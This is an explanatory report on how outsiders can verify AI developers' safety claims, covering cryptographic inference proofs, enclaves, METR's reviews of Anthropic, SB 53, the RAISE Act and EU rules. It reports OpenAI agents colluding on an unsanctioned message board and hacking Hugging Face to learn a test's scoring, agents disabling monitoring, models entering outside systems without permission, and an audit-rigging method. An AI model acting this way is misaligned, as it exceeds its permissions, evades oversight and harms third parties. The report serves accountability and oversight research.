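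Anthropic's researchers built the system with Claude's help. Because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, they proved the system's main guarantees in Lean, a proof-checking program. They don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system. Constantin quotes Anthropic as calling the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

Solberg's Sable checks more of each reply but gives up secrecy.

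| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters (17 billion active) | 32 billion parameters |
| Time compared with running the model | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What one proof checks | One token by default | The whole reply, including random sampling and where it stops |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
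| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The two overhead figures are only roughly comparable, because each system's developers used a different way of running the model as their baseline. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. Sable therefore suits open models, or an auditor who needs only a limited number of proofs.

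### Cheaper checks

A developer can greatly reduce the computation a proof requires if outsiders will accept weaker evidence. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the developer commits to the value of every artificial neuron during a run. The checker picks a random neuron in the output and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it, then picks one of those at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the prompt.

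The researchers follow a whole path because single random checks failed in their experiments. When two models gave different answers, the differences usually showed up only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would probably miss them. Preparing the evidence takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full proof. In tests on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, the method caught every substitution of a very different model, and the researchers' attempts at forgery failed.

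This method would expose a company that charged for a large model and ran a small one. It is less suited to safety claims, because the model a developer tested may be nearly identical to the one it sells, except for some extra training that makes the tested model refuse more often. The method also reveals some of the model's internal numerical values.

The same paper describes a way to settle disputes with little computation if two servers run the model and at least one is honest. If their answers differ, a referee asks both for their state halfway through the calculation. If those states match, the error is in the second half; if not, it is in the first. The referee can keep halving the range this way to find the first disputed step among a billion in about 30 rounds, and then needs to check only that step. If the model is secret, the developer would have to trust a second company with its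 weights.

*Maverick* (2026), which is unrelated to Meta's model of the same name, shifts the work of verification to the customer, so the server only has to run the model. For a 400 GB version of Llama 4, the customer stores 3.3 GB of data and uses it to check replies as they arrive.

### When the developer knows the questions

Even a perfect proof can certify a bad model, as Luck and colleagues showed with the rigged model they built. They describe an insurance company that wants to deny claims but has to pass an accuracy audit. Suppose the company knows the audit cases in advance. It proceeds as follows:

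1. It puts the audit cases into its training data with the correct decisions.
2. It surrounds each one with almost identical cases marked "deny".
3. It trains the model honestly on all of this and commits to the result.
4. It proves, truthfully, that the committed model gets the audit cases right.

The model learned to decide correctly on the audit cases and to deny nearly everything else. The company could add a genuine proof that it trained the model as it said, because the fraud is in its choice of training data. An auditor might compare the training data statistically with the audit data, but the company can add extra copies of the audit cases until the two datasets look alike.

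Luck and colleagues ran the attack on six public datasets, with audits of up to 1,000 records, and it still worked when the company knew only a small share of the records. Most experiments used decision trees, which are much simpler than language models, and the results for neural networks are preliminary. The lesson about timing applies to any model, because developers can train on a test they have seen.

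Their remedy is for the developer to commit to its model before the auditor draws the questions at random. The auditor can calculate how many questions are enough. With n questions, the chance that the measured score is off by δ or more is at most

2e^(−2nδ²)

This comes to about 0.0007 for a margin of 2 percentage points (δ = 0.02) and 10,000 questions. The invented developer needs far fewer questions because its score of 37.4% is 12.6 points below its limit of 50%. A model whose true score on questions of this kind is 50% or more has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring 37.4% or lower on 240 questions.

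In this scheme the auditor sends the questions to the developer, so each set can be used for only one audit. Writing 240 new questions about biological weapons for every version of a model would be slow and expensive. With an enclave, the developer never sees the questions, so the evaluator can reuse them. The reserve prompts in the Gemini pilot also ruled out this attack, provided that nobody had leaked them.

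Fresh questions don't help with claims about training, because the developer chooses the training data. Luck and colleagues examined a scheme for proving that a company had trained its model with a standard method for protecting personal data. The company could weaken certain people's protection by copying their records several times before training, and still produce a valid proof.

### Trusting the chip

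Anyone who relies on an enclave has to trust its manufacturer and hope that nobody else has found a way to break into it. Schnabl and colleagues list several attacks published since 2021, including one that gives the processor false information about where its data sit in memory. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the vendor does not promise protection against sophisticated physical attacks on the H100. In the Gemini pilot, Google was not supposed to see the prompts, but it had physical control of the machine and so was the company best placed to attempt such an attack.

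Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A cheat would then have to break all of them to forge the result, but breaking any one would be enough to steal the weights or the questions.

If someone extracts a chip's signing key in 2030, they can forge an attestation and date it 2026. A genuine attestation from 2026 would then be weak evidence unless someone had entered it in a transparency log or had it timestamped before the key leaked. The attestation also records the chip's firmware version, so a checker can reject attestations from versions later found to be faulty.

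FlashProve's proofs depend on hash functions rather than a chip's secret, and Anthropic says even a quantum computer could not forge them. That is a reason to accept the extra computing for a claim that may stay sealed for ten years.

### Weak tests and discarded runs

Neither method can improve a poor test. If the evaluator asks easy questions or makes no serious effort to draw out the model's abilities, the attestation will accurately record a meaningless score. A preregistered plan helps, because outsiders can compare the hash of the test code in the attestation with the one in the registry. Some tests are also poorly suited to an enclave. For example, an evaluator cannot test what a model can do with live web access in an environment designed to send nothing out.

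The developer may also run the test many times. *Double Blind Evals* cites research showing that one leading company tried 27 private versions of its model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, before publishing the best scorer. Even if enclaves had certified all 27 results, the company could still have shown only one. In a double-blind test, the evaluator approves every run, so it can report how many there were. A developer that makes zero-knowledge proofs on its own can repeat the test as often as it likes and discard the results it doesn't want, unless it has to announce each run in a registry first.

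### Which model is "Model 4.5"?

Developers change their models after release, often without renaming them. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, points out that the "Model 4.5" people use today may not be the one they use tomorrow. Tang proposes that developers include a hash of each released version in its name, and compares this with operating systems, whose makers can publish a hash for every component so anyone can confirm that two copies are the same.

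Hashing each component separately would be especially useful for AI, because a chatbot's behaviour depends on its hidden instructions, safety filters and tools as well as its weights. If a developer changed only a filter, outsiders would see that the weights were the same, and the evaluator could repeat just the tests that depend on the filter.

A published hash is still only a claim, since a developer could switch models and keep publishing the old hash. The session records in *Attestable Audits* would reveal the switch, as would a FlashProve proof, but proving every reply would be far too expensive. The developer could instead commit to all its replies each day, then prove a few that an outsider chooses at random. FlashProve already works on requests after the model has answered them. Even at 95 times the normal cost, proving one reply in 10,000 would add less than 1% to the computing bill.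 If the developer had used a different model for 1% of its replies, 500 random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. This will become practical only when the proofs can handle replies of ordinary length and the sampling used to generate them.

Tang also wants developers to run their published safety tests inside an enclave that records complete transcripts, and to place the exact model tested in escrow. The model might be released, for example, once public models had overtaken it on every danger the developer tracks, so that publishing it would no longer add much risk. Anyone could then check the model's hash and repeat the tests.

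The repeated tests would not match the originals perfectly because chips round numbers differently. With the same random seed, reruns usually agree on over 98% of tokens. That is close enough to confirm a score on short questions, but in a hacking test that runs for hours, one different word early on can lead the model to try a different approach.

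## Reviewers and governments that see the confidential version

Even when an enclave certifies a score, someone has to read the questions and answers to judge whether the test was good. A developer can show that material to an outsider the public trusts, who can then report as much as secrecy allows. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, has read Anthropic's confidential risk reports since 2025. In August 2026 it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, and in that case governments read the confidential material.

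### What METR saw of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first report, from summer 2025, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic shared: redacted and unredacted versions of the report, a critique by Anthropic's internal reviewers, samples of test data, and the evidence behind an earlier safety decision.

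METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its conclusion would depend on, such as that Anthropic knew of no special reason to think the test results were misleading. METR wanted to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. By the time it published, it had managed only one interview and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR may not publish the answers.

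Anthropic first told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which staff read for signs of trouble. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. If Anthropic had only published a hash of its first answer, the mistake would have gone uncorrected.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether the benefit of secrecy outweighed the loss to the public, and whether the missing text was relevant to METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small, clearly marked and justified. When a redacted estimate mattered to its conclusion, METR asked for a public summary. Anthropic added a statement that it had shared such an estimate with METR, but did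 not give the figure.

METR went on to review several more reports, on changing terms.

| Review published | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Full report, internal documents, written and spoken answers | Could check it before publication; changed nothing |
| March 2026 | Full report, draft of an internal critique, answers to over two dozen questions | Could veto it; METR reworded one passage |
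| October 2026 | The internal report only | Could veto or redact it; redacted nothing |
| November 2026 | Private report and extensive internal data | Could redact anything non-public |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) examines five redacted passages one by one. Anthropic had marked four as intellectual property and one as a matter of public safety. METR agreed that publishing them would do Anthropic some harm without telling the public much about the risk. But it noted that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little harm.

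METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but it thought parts of the argument were weak. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of what the model could do on its own was a small survey of its employees, and METR doubted that it would reliably detect worrying new abilities. METR also suspected that the model behaved well in some tests because it recognised them as tests. METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

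Readers can't follow all of METR's reasoning. METR withdrew or downgraded several objections after Anthropic gave it private explanations, and the public knows only that those explanations satisfied METR. In another private exchange, Anthropic admitted that one of its published tests had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more wary of the other tests.

In May, METR (2026) objected that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It published its original review, an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and a list of the differences. This is good practice because developers tend to fix problems during a review. In the 2025 review, METR's count of significant issues fell from six to three between drafts, and its count of minor issues fell from 17 to nine. Readers of the final version alone can't see most of what changed.

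The veto was a more serious weakness, because if a company can stop a review from appearing, the public may see only the favourable ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had this power over their October review. They changed no conclusions and made only minor edits in response to the company's comments.

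### The public report and the private one

Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

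METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's disagreement mattered because Anthropic uses such thresholds to decide when a danger is getting close. A hash of the private report would have let people check later that its wording hadn't changed, but only someone who had read both the private and public versions could tell the public in November that they differed.

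By then Anthropic had given METR much more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described this as "employee-like access". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or three times as fast would not be surprising.

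METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

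Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers learned from six days on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice because of gaps in the data.

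The team found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The team could establish this from records of the agents' messages and reasoning, without relying on OpenAI's description of events.

The investigators could not check everything OpenAI had said. They had no access to the main model involved, so they could only quote OpenAI's statement that the company had deactivated and encrypted it and that its own researchers could not use it either. They also could not rerun the model under slightly different conditions to see what else it would have done.

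The investigation focused mostly on July 7 to 13, which OpenAI had defined as the period of the incident. OpenAI says that five agents ran commands on its research computers and retrieved private grading code on July 19, after that period. An accurate report on one week can mislead the public about how common such behaviour was.

The volume of records was another problem. The team used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, paid for by OpenAI, to get through them. It relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a minor part in the incident. In at least one case, an AI-written summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators caught that error, but with only six days, they had little time to look for others.

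Even so, outsiders learned far more from METR's report than they had from OpenAI's. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two in Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He thought OpenAI's report mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the main questions unanswered, while METR's showed behaviour more extreme than he had been considering.

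The report persuaded readers partly because it included so much evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators were not lying, but they could judge for themselves what the evidence meant and tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra admits that the Hugging Face report fell short of this because the team described its methods but did not share its prompts or code. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell much further short.

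### The weaknesses that nobody would name

The public has even less evidence for judging the cryptography statement of December 5, 2026. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They said they had consulted the US government closely "on what to disclose and when". Anthropic had published hashes of withheld findings when it announced Mythos in April, but the December statement contains no hashes.

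Two governments supported the claim. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA) referred to the discoveries on December 2, when it told operators of national security systems to adopt post-quantum encryption immediately. The NSA also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid". He said it concerned algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat.

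This is good evidence that the weaknesses are real, because neither agency had an obvious reason to invent an embarrassing problem. It's unclear from Whitehouse's quoted words whether British mathematicians checked the work or relied on the NSA. Outsiders also have only the companies' word that they made their discoveries separately, and can't tell how much the models contributed.

Others who had been briefed could say little more. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it’s a big deal." Prince advised organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography could be at risk. Both protect web traffic, online banking and card payments, so his advice hardly narrows down what the companies had found.

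### What a salted hash would have added

Each company could have written a file containing the name of the algorithm, the full method, any working code, the model's identifier and the log of the model's work. It could then have hashed the file with a 256-bit salt and printed the 64-character hash at the bottom of the statement.

Suppose a university team publishes an attack on a common algorithm in 2028, and Anthropic says this was the weakness it had found. Nobody could check, because the statement would fit almost any attack. If Anthropic had already published a hash of the file describing its attack, it could release the file and cryptographers could compare the two methods. They could also test whether Anthropic's attack worked, which is much easier than testing whether a model is safe. The hash would also stop either company from quietly exaggerating a modest result later.

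If Anthropic had published a hash on the day of discovery in August, and later linked it to the statement, everyone would know that a model existing in August could find such a weakness. Rival developers and foreign intelligence agencies could compare that model with their own and estimate how soon they would catch up. If OpenAI's hash had followed three weeks later, they would also know how quickly a second laboratory could do the same. The companies may have withheld their "exact discovery timelines" for reasons like these.

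A hash first published on December 5 would have avoided nearly all of this, though it would have shown only that the file existed by the day of the announcement. Thousands of people would have copied the statement within hours, and their copies would have dated the hash without a digital signature. To be able to prove an earlier date later, each company could have entered an unlabelled hash in a busy transparency log on the day of discovery and told nobody which entry was its own.

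Even if the hash is salted, a thief who steals both the file and the salt can prove to a buyer that the file is genuine by recomputing the published hash. Without a hash, the buyer would have to test the attack or take the thief's word. The companies could reduce this risk by storing the salt separately from the file.

Someone would also have to decide when to open the file. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, but other organisations will probably take years longer. Attackers may have recorded encrypted traffic to decrypt later, so the method could still do harm after everyone has switched. But researchers and the owners of old equipment need the details to judge what is safe to keep using.

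The companies hold the files, but they have already let the US government influence what they disclose. That government is not a neutral judge. The NSA and GCHQ, which the British centre belongs to, both break codes as well as protect systems, so either might prefer to keep a useful attack secret. A fairer arrangement would set a default date for opening the files and require anyone seeking a delay to persuade several trustees, including some outside government. The companies announced no such arrangement.

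### Who lets the reviewer in

| | METR's reviews of Anthropic | METR's investigation at OpenAI | Official confirmation in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who granted access | Anthropic | OpenAI | The companies told the US government, and the NSA briefed Britain |
| Payment | None for the autumn 2026 assessment, but free use of Anthropic's models | OpenAI covered the AI processing | Taxpayers fund the agencies |
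| Permission to publish | Anthropic could veto some reviews; in November it could redact | OpenAI could redact | The companies consulted the US government on what to disclose |
| What a later reader can recheck | METR's reasoning and the public evidence | Quoted records and a description of the methods, without prompts or code | Nothing, until somebody publishes the weaknesses |

Anthropic says that an independent evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial part of this standard reasonably well. *Updates* reports that METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But METR can't review confidential material without a developer's permission, and a developer that disliked one review could decline the next. METR's published disagreements suggest that this hasn't silenced it,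 but outsiders would find it harder to notice if it had softened a criticism to protect its access.

A developer can also withdraw before anything becomes public. In a pilot that METR ran with several companies, each could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Silent withdrawal has much the same effect as selective opening, because the public sees which companies stayed but not whether any left.

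Each additional reviewer is another place where secrets can leak. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and has staff refer to unreleased models by code names (METR, 2026). In March 2026, attackers stole a key that gave them access to public models at METR's expense. In May, others tried to reach internal data through a system component that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that none of the attackers obtained anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses (METR, 2026).

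Despite these weaknesses, a reviewer can judge evidence and wording, which a hash cannot do. METR could say that a staff survey was poor evidence, that a redaction hid nothing important, and that a public sentence was more confident than the private one behind it. Preparing for a reviewer can also uncover missed incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had got into real outside systems without permission. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case.

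Cotra doubts that verification is the most urgent task, because companies' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. Hashing a vague claim would not make it any easier to check. A reviewer who can ask questions may get a company to make a more definite claim, which the company could then commit to.

The two methods also work well together. METR could publish a salted hash of each confidential document it relied on, next to its verdict. If Anthropic released the document years later, readers could confirm that METR had seen the same version and judge whether its verdict was fair. METR would not need to keep a copy, which would leave less to steal, but without one the check would depend on Anthropic still having the document and the salt.

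## Laws that allow redaction but require the records to be kept

METR needed Anthropic's permission to read its files, but a state attorney general with a subpoena would not. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety documents. Developers may redact parts of these documents but must keep the redacted text for five years. A similar New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers that follow the European Union's code of practice send the regulator an unredacted report.

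### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 calculations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They have to produce three kinds of document:

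- **A framework**, published online, that describes how the company sets danger thresholds, tests its models, uses outside assessors and protects its weights.
- **A transparency report** for each new model, published by the day of release, that summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part outsiders played. The company can include this in the system card, the long document that developers already publish with a new model.
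- **A confidential summary** of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the company uses internally. It goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

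SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If the hypothetical developer had promised stricter safeguards at 50%, ignoring a score of 52% would break the law. The company could still raise the limit to 55%, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The model could therefore be on sale for weeks before outsiders learned of the new limit.

The public never sees the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state does have a dated copy that the developer can't revise unnoticed, but only of a summary. According to a California Legislature analysis, late amendments removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

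SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing what the redaction protects. Commercial sensitivity alone is not a permitted reason. Anthropic, which published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, once labelled a passage in a risk report as intellectual property when METR thought it was merely commercially sensitive. To redact such a passage under SB 53, the company would have to show that it was a trade secret.

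SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lied about catastrophic risk would break the law without facing this fine.

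### One redacted paragraph

Suppose the developer releases its model on March 1, 2027, and reports an average score of 37.4% on the biological weapons test. One paragraph of its report describes an extra run in which a tester tried an unusual prompting method and the model scored 52%. The method would help attackers, so the company blacks out the whole paragraph and labels it "Elicitation method, withheld for public safety." Readers cannot tell that the paragraph also contained a score above the company's limit.

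The company keeps the original, and no state office receives a copy. SB 53 does not specify how the company must store it or when the five years begin. If they begin on publication, the company may delete the paragraph on March 1, 2032, even if people are still using the model.

In 2029 an employee who works on risk assessment tells the Attorney General about the paragraph. SB 53 prohibits the company from retaliating if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that it had broken the law. SB 53 does not expressly give the state power to demand the unredacted text, but California's general law on investigations lets the Attorney General subpoena documents before filing a lawsuit and ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

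With the paragraph, the Attorney General could argue that the company had redacted too much, since it could have published the score without the method. The state could also argue that 37.4% was misleading on its own, or that the company had ignored its own framework. The company would probably reply that the extra run was exploratory, that its framework counted only the average, and that it had acted in good faith. A dated, unaltered record from 2027 would help whichever side was right.

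If the company has lost the redacted paragraph, the state has a weaker case. The penalty clause covers missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the framework, but does not mention failing to keep redacted text. The Attorney General could try California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful business practice, but its civil penalties are only $2,500 per violation. A company with something to hide might find it cheaper to lose the paragraph than to produce it. Deleting it after learning of an investigation would be much riskier, because courts punish the destruction of evidence.

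The company could more easily have left the extra run out of its report, since SB 53 requires only summaries of risk assessments. It would then have had no redaction to justify and no record of the run that the five-year rule required it to keep. The rule also doesn't cover the full test logs, which outsiders would need to check the score, because a summary can leave them out too.

California had considered a broader duty in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with the dates of any revisions, for as long as the model was available plus five years, and to give the Attorney General access to it. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee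 analysis, but the final law does not require them.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats SB 53 more favourably, as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and must ensure that it gets enough information about serious incidents. California has since passed laws that set standards for independent AI audits, as CBS News reports in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. If auditors under those standards read the full test logs, they would fill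 much of the gap that summaries leave.

### What the lawsuit against OpenAI has opened

California's first major test of a developer's safety claims relied on older laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists the legal grounds as the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance (interfering with rights that a whole community shares).

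SB 53's incident-reporting rule was little help. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but most kinds of incident qualify only if someone is hurt or a catastrophe occurs. The one exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover these hacks and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers this a mistake.

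Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on September 30. According to Xinhua, Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public. The two alleged totals may use different definitions of an incident. The larger number reached the public through investigators OpenAI had not chosen. METR's investigation had concentrated on a single week in July.

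The lawsuit can now reveal much more through discovery, the stage in which each side can demand documents, put written questions to the other and question its employees under oath. The judge can order OpenAI to comply if it refuses a proper request, and can penalize it for destroying relevant evidence, up to deciding an issue against it.

Discovery doesn't automatically make records public. Judges often approve protective orders that let lawyers and expert witnesses read trade secrets but forbid them to share what they learn. The public usually sees a document only when one side uses it at trial or files it to support an argument on the merits. Even then, a California judge can seal it after finding an interest that outweighs the public's right of access. If the parties settle first, most of the files may never become public.

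Some of the most important records will date from before July. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Internal warnings and forecasts could support or undermine that claim, but OpenAI's later reports cannot establish what its staff expected beforehand.

OpenAI responds that the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who points to the detailed technical and independent reports the company has published since the attack. Bonta's complaint uses the company's openness against it by citing OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers' lawyers may conclude that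 it is safer to publish less. A legal duty to disclose weakens that argument, because withholding information then carries a risk too.

The civil penalties may be small. They would total $265,000 if the court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. Courts can also count violations in ways that produce much larger sums. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works. No penalty under SB 53 itself is publicly known. Bonta and a state senator have also introduced a bill to slow AI development and manage its risks better, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

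### The unredacted report in Europe

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which covers these models in its Safety and Security chapter. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements another way.

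A developer that follows the Code gives a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, by the time it puts the model on the EU market. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the risks acceptable, describes its evaluations and safeguards, and includes any available reports from outside evaluators. It also supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the Office asks. The developer draws the samples itself, so the Office has to trust that they are random.

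The developer can't redact the AI Office's copy of the report unless national security law requires it. If the Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The public gets a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The developer may remove anything from the summary that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

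In Europe, the AI Office would have had the hypothetical developer's paragraph since March 2027. The company would gain nothing by altering its own copy in 2028, and the Office would not need a whistleblower to learn that the paragraph existed. The Office would therefore have most of the benefits of a hash, but the public would still have to trust what the Office said.

The Code also covers records that California's rule leaves out. Under it, a developer keeps detailed documentation of its evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five years.

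Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and obtain access to a model, including its source code, to run its own evaluation. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also impose this fine on a developer that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, such as a doctored file. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission is not known to have fined any developer under these powers.

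Incident reporting is weaker in Europe too. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act's definition of a serious incident may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The definition includes serious harm to property, but "property" appears to mean physical objects, and the attack damaged none. The Commission recognises in its guidelines that the definition fits general-purpose models badly. The Code partly fills the gap by asking developers to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

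### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final text of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the final version is closer to California's law than the earlier version was. The codified redaction clause, published in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), is nearly identical to California's. It permits redaction on the same grounds and requires the records to be kept for the same five years.

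Legislators dropped a broader duty here too. The superseded text, available in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their entire safety protocol, with records and dates of every update. These records would have shown whether a company had loosened its rules shortly before a release.

The final Act is stricter than SB 53 in other ways. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer must also file a disclosure statement with a new state office before developing or operating a frontier model in New York. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000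 a day.

That office, known as DIGIT, opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Nobody can have broken the Act yet, but a week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce it, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

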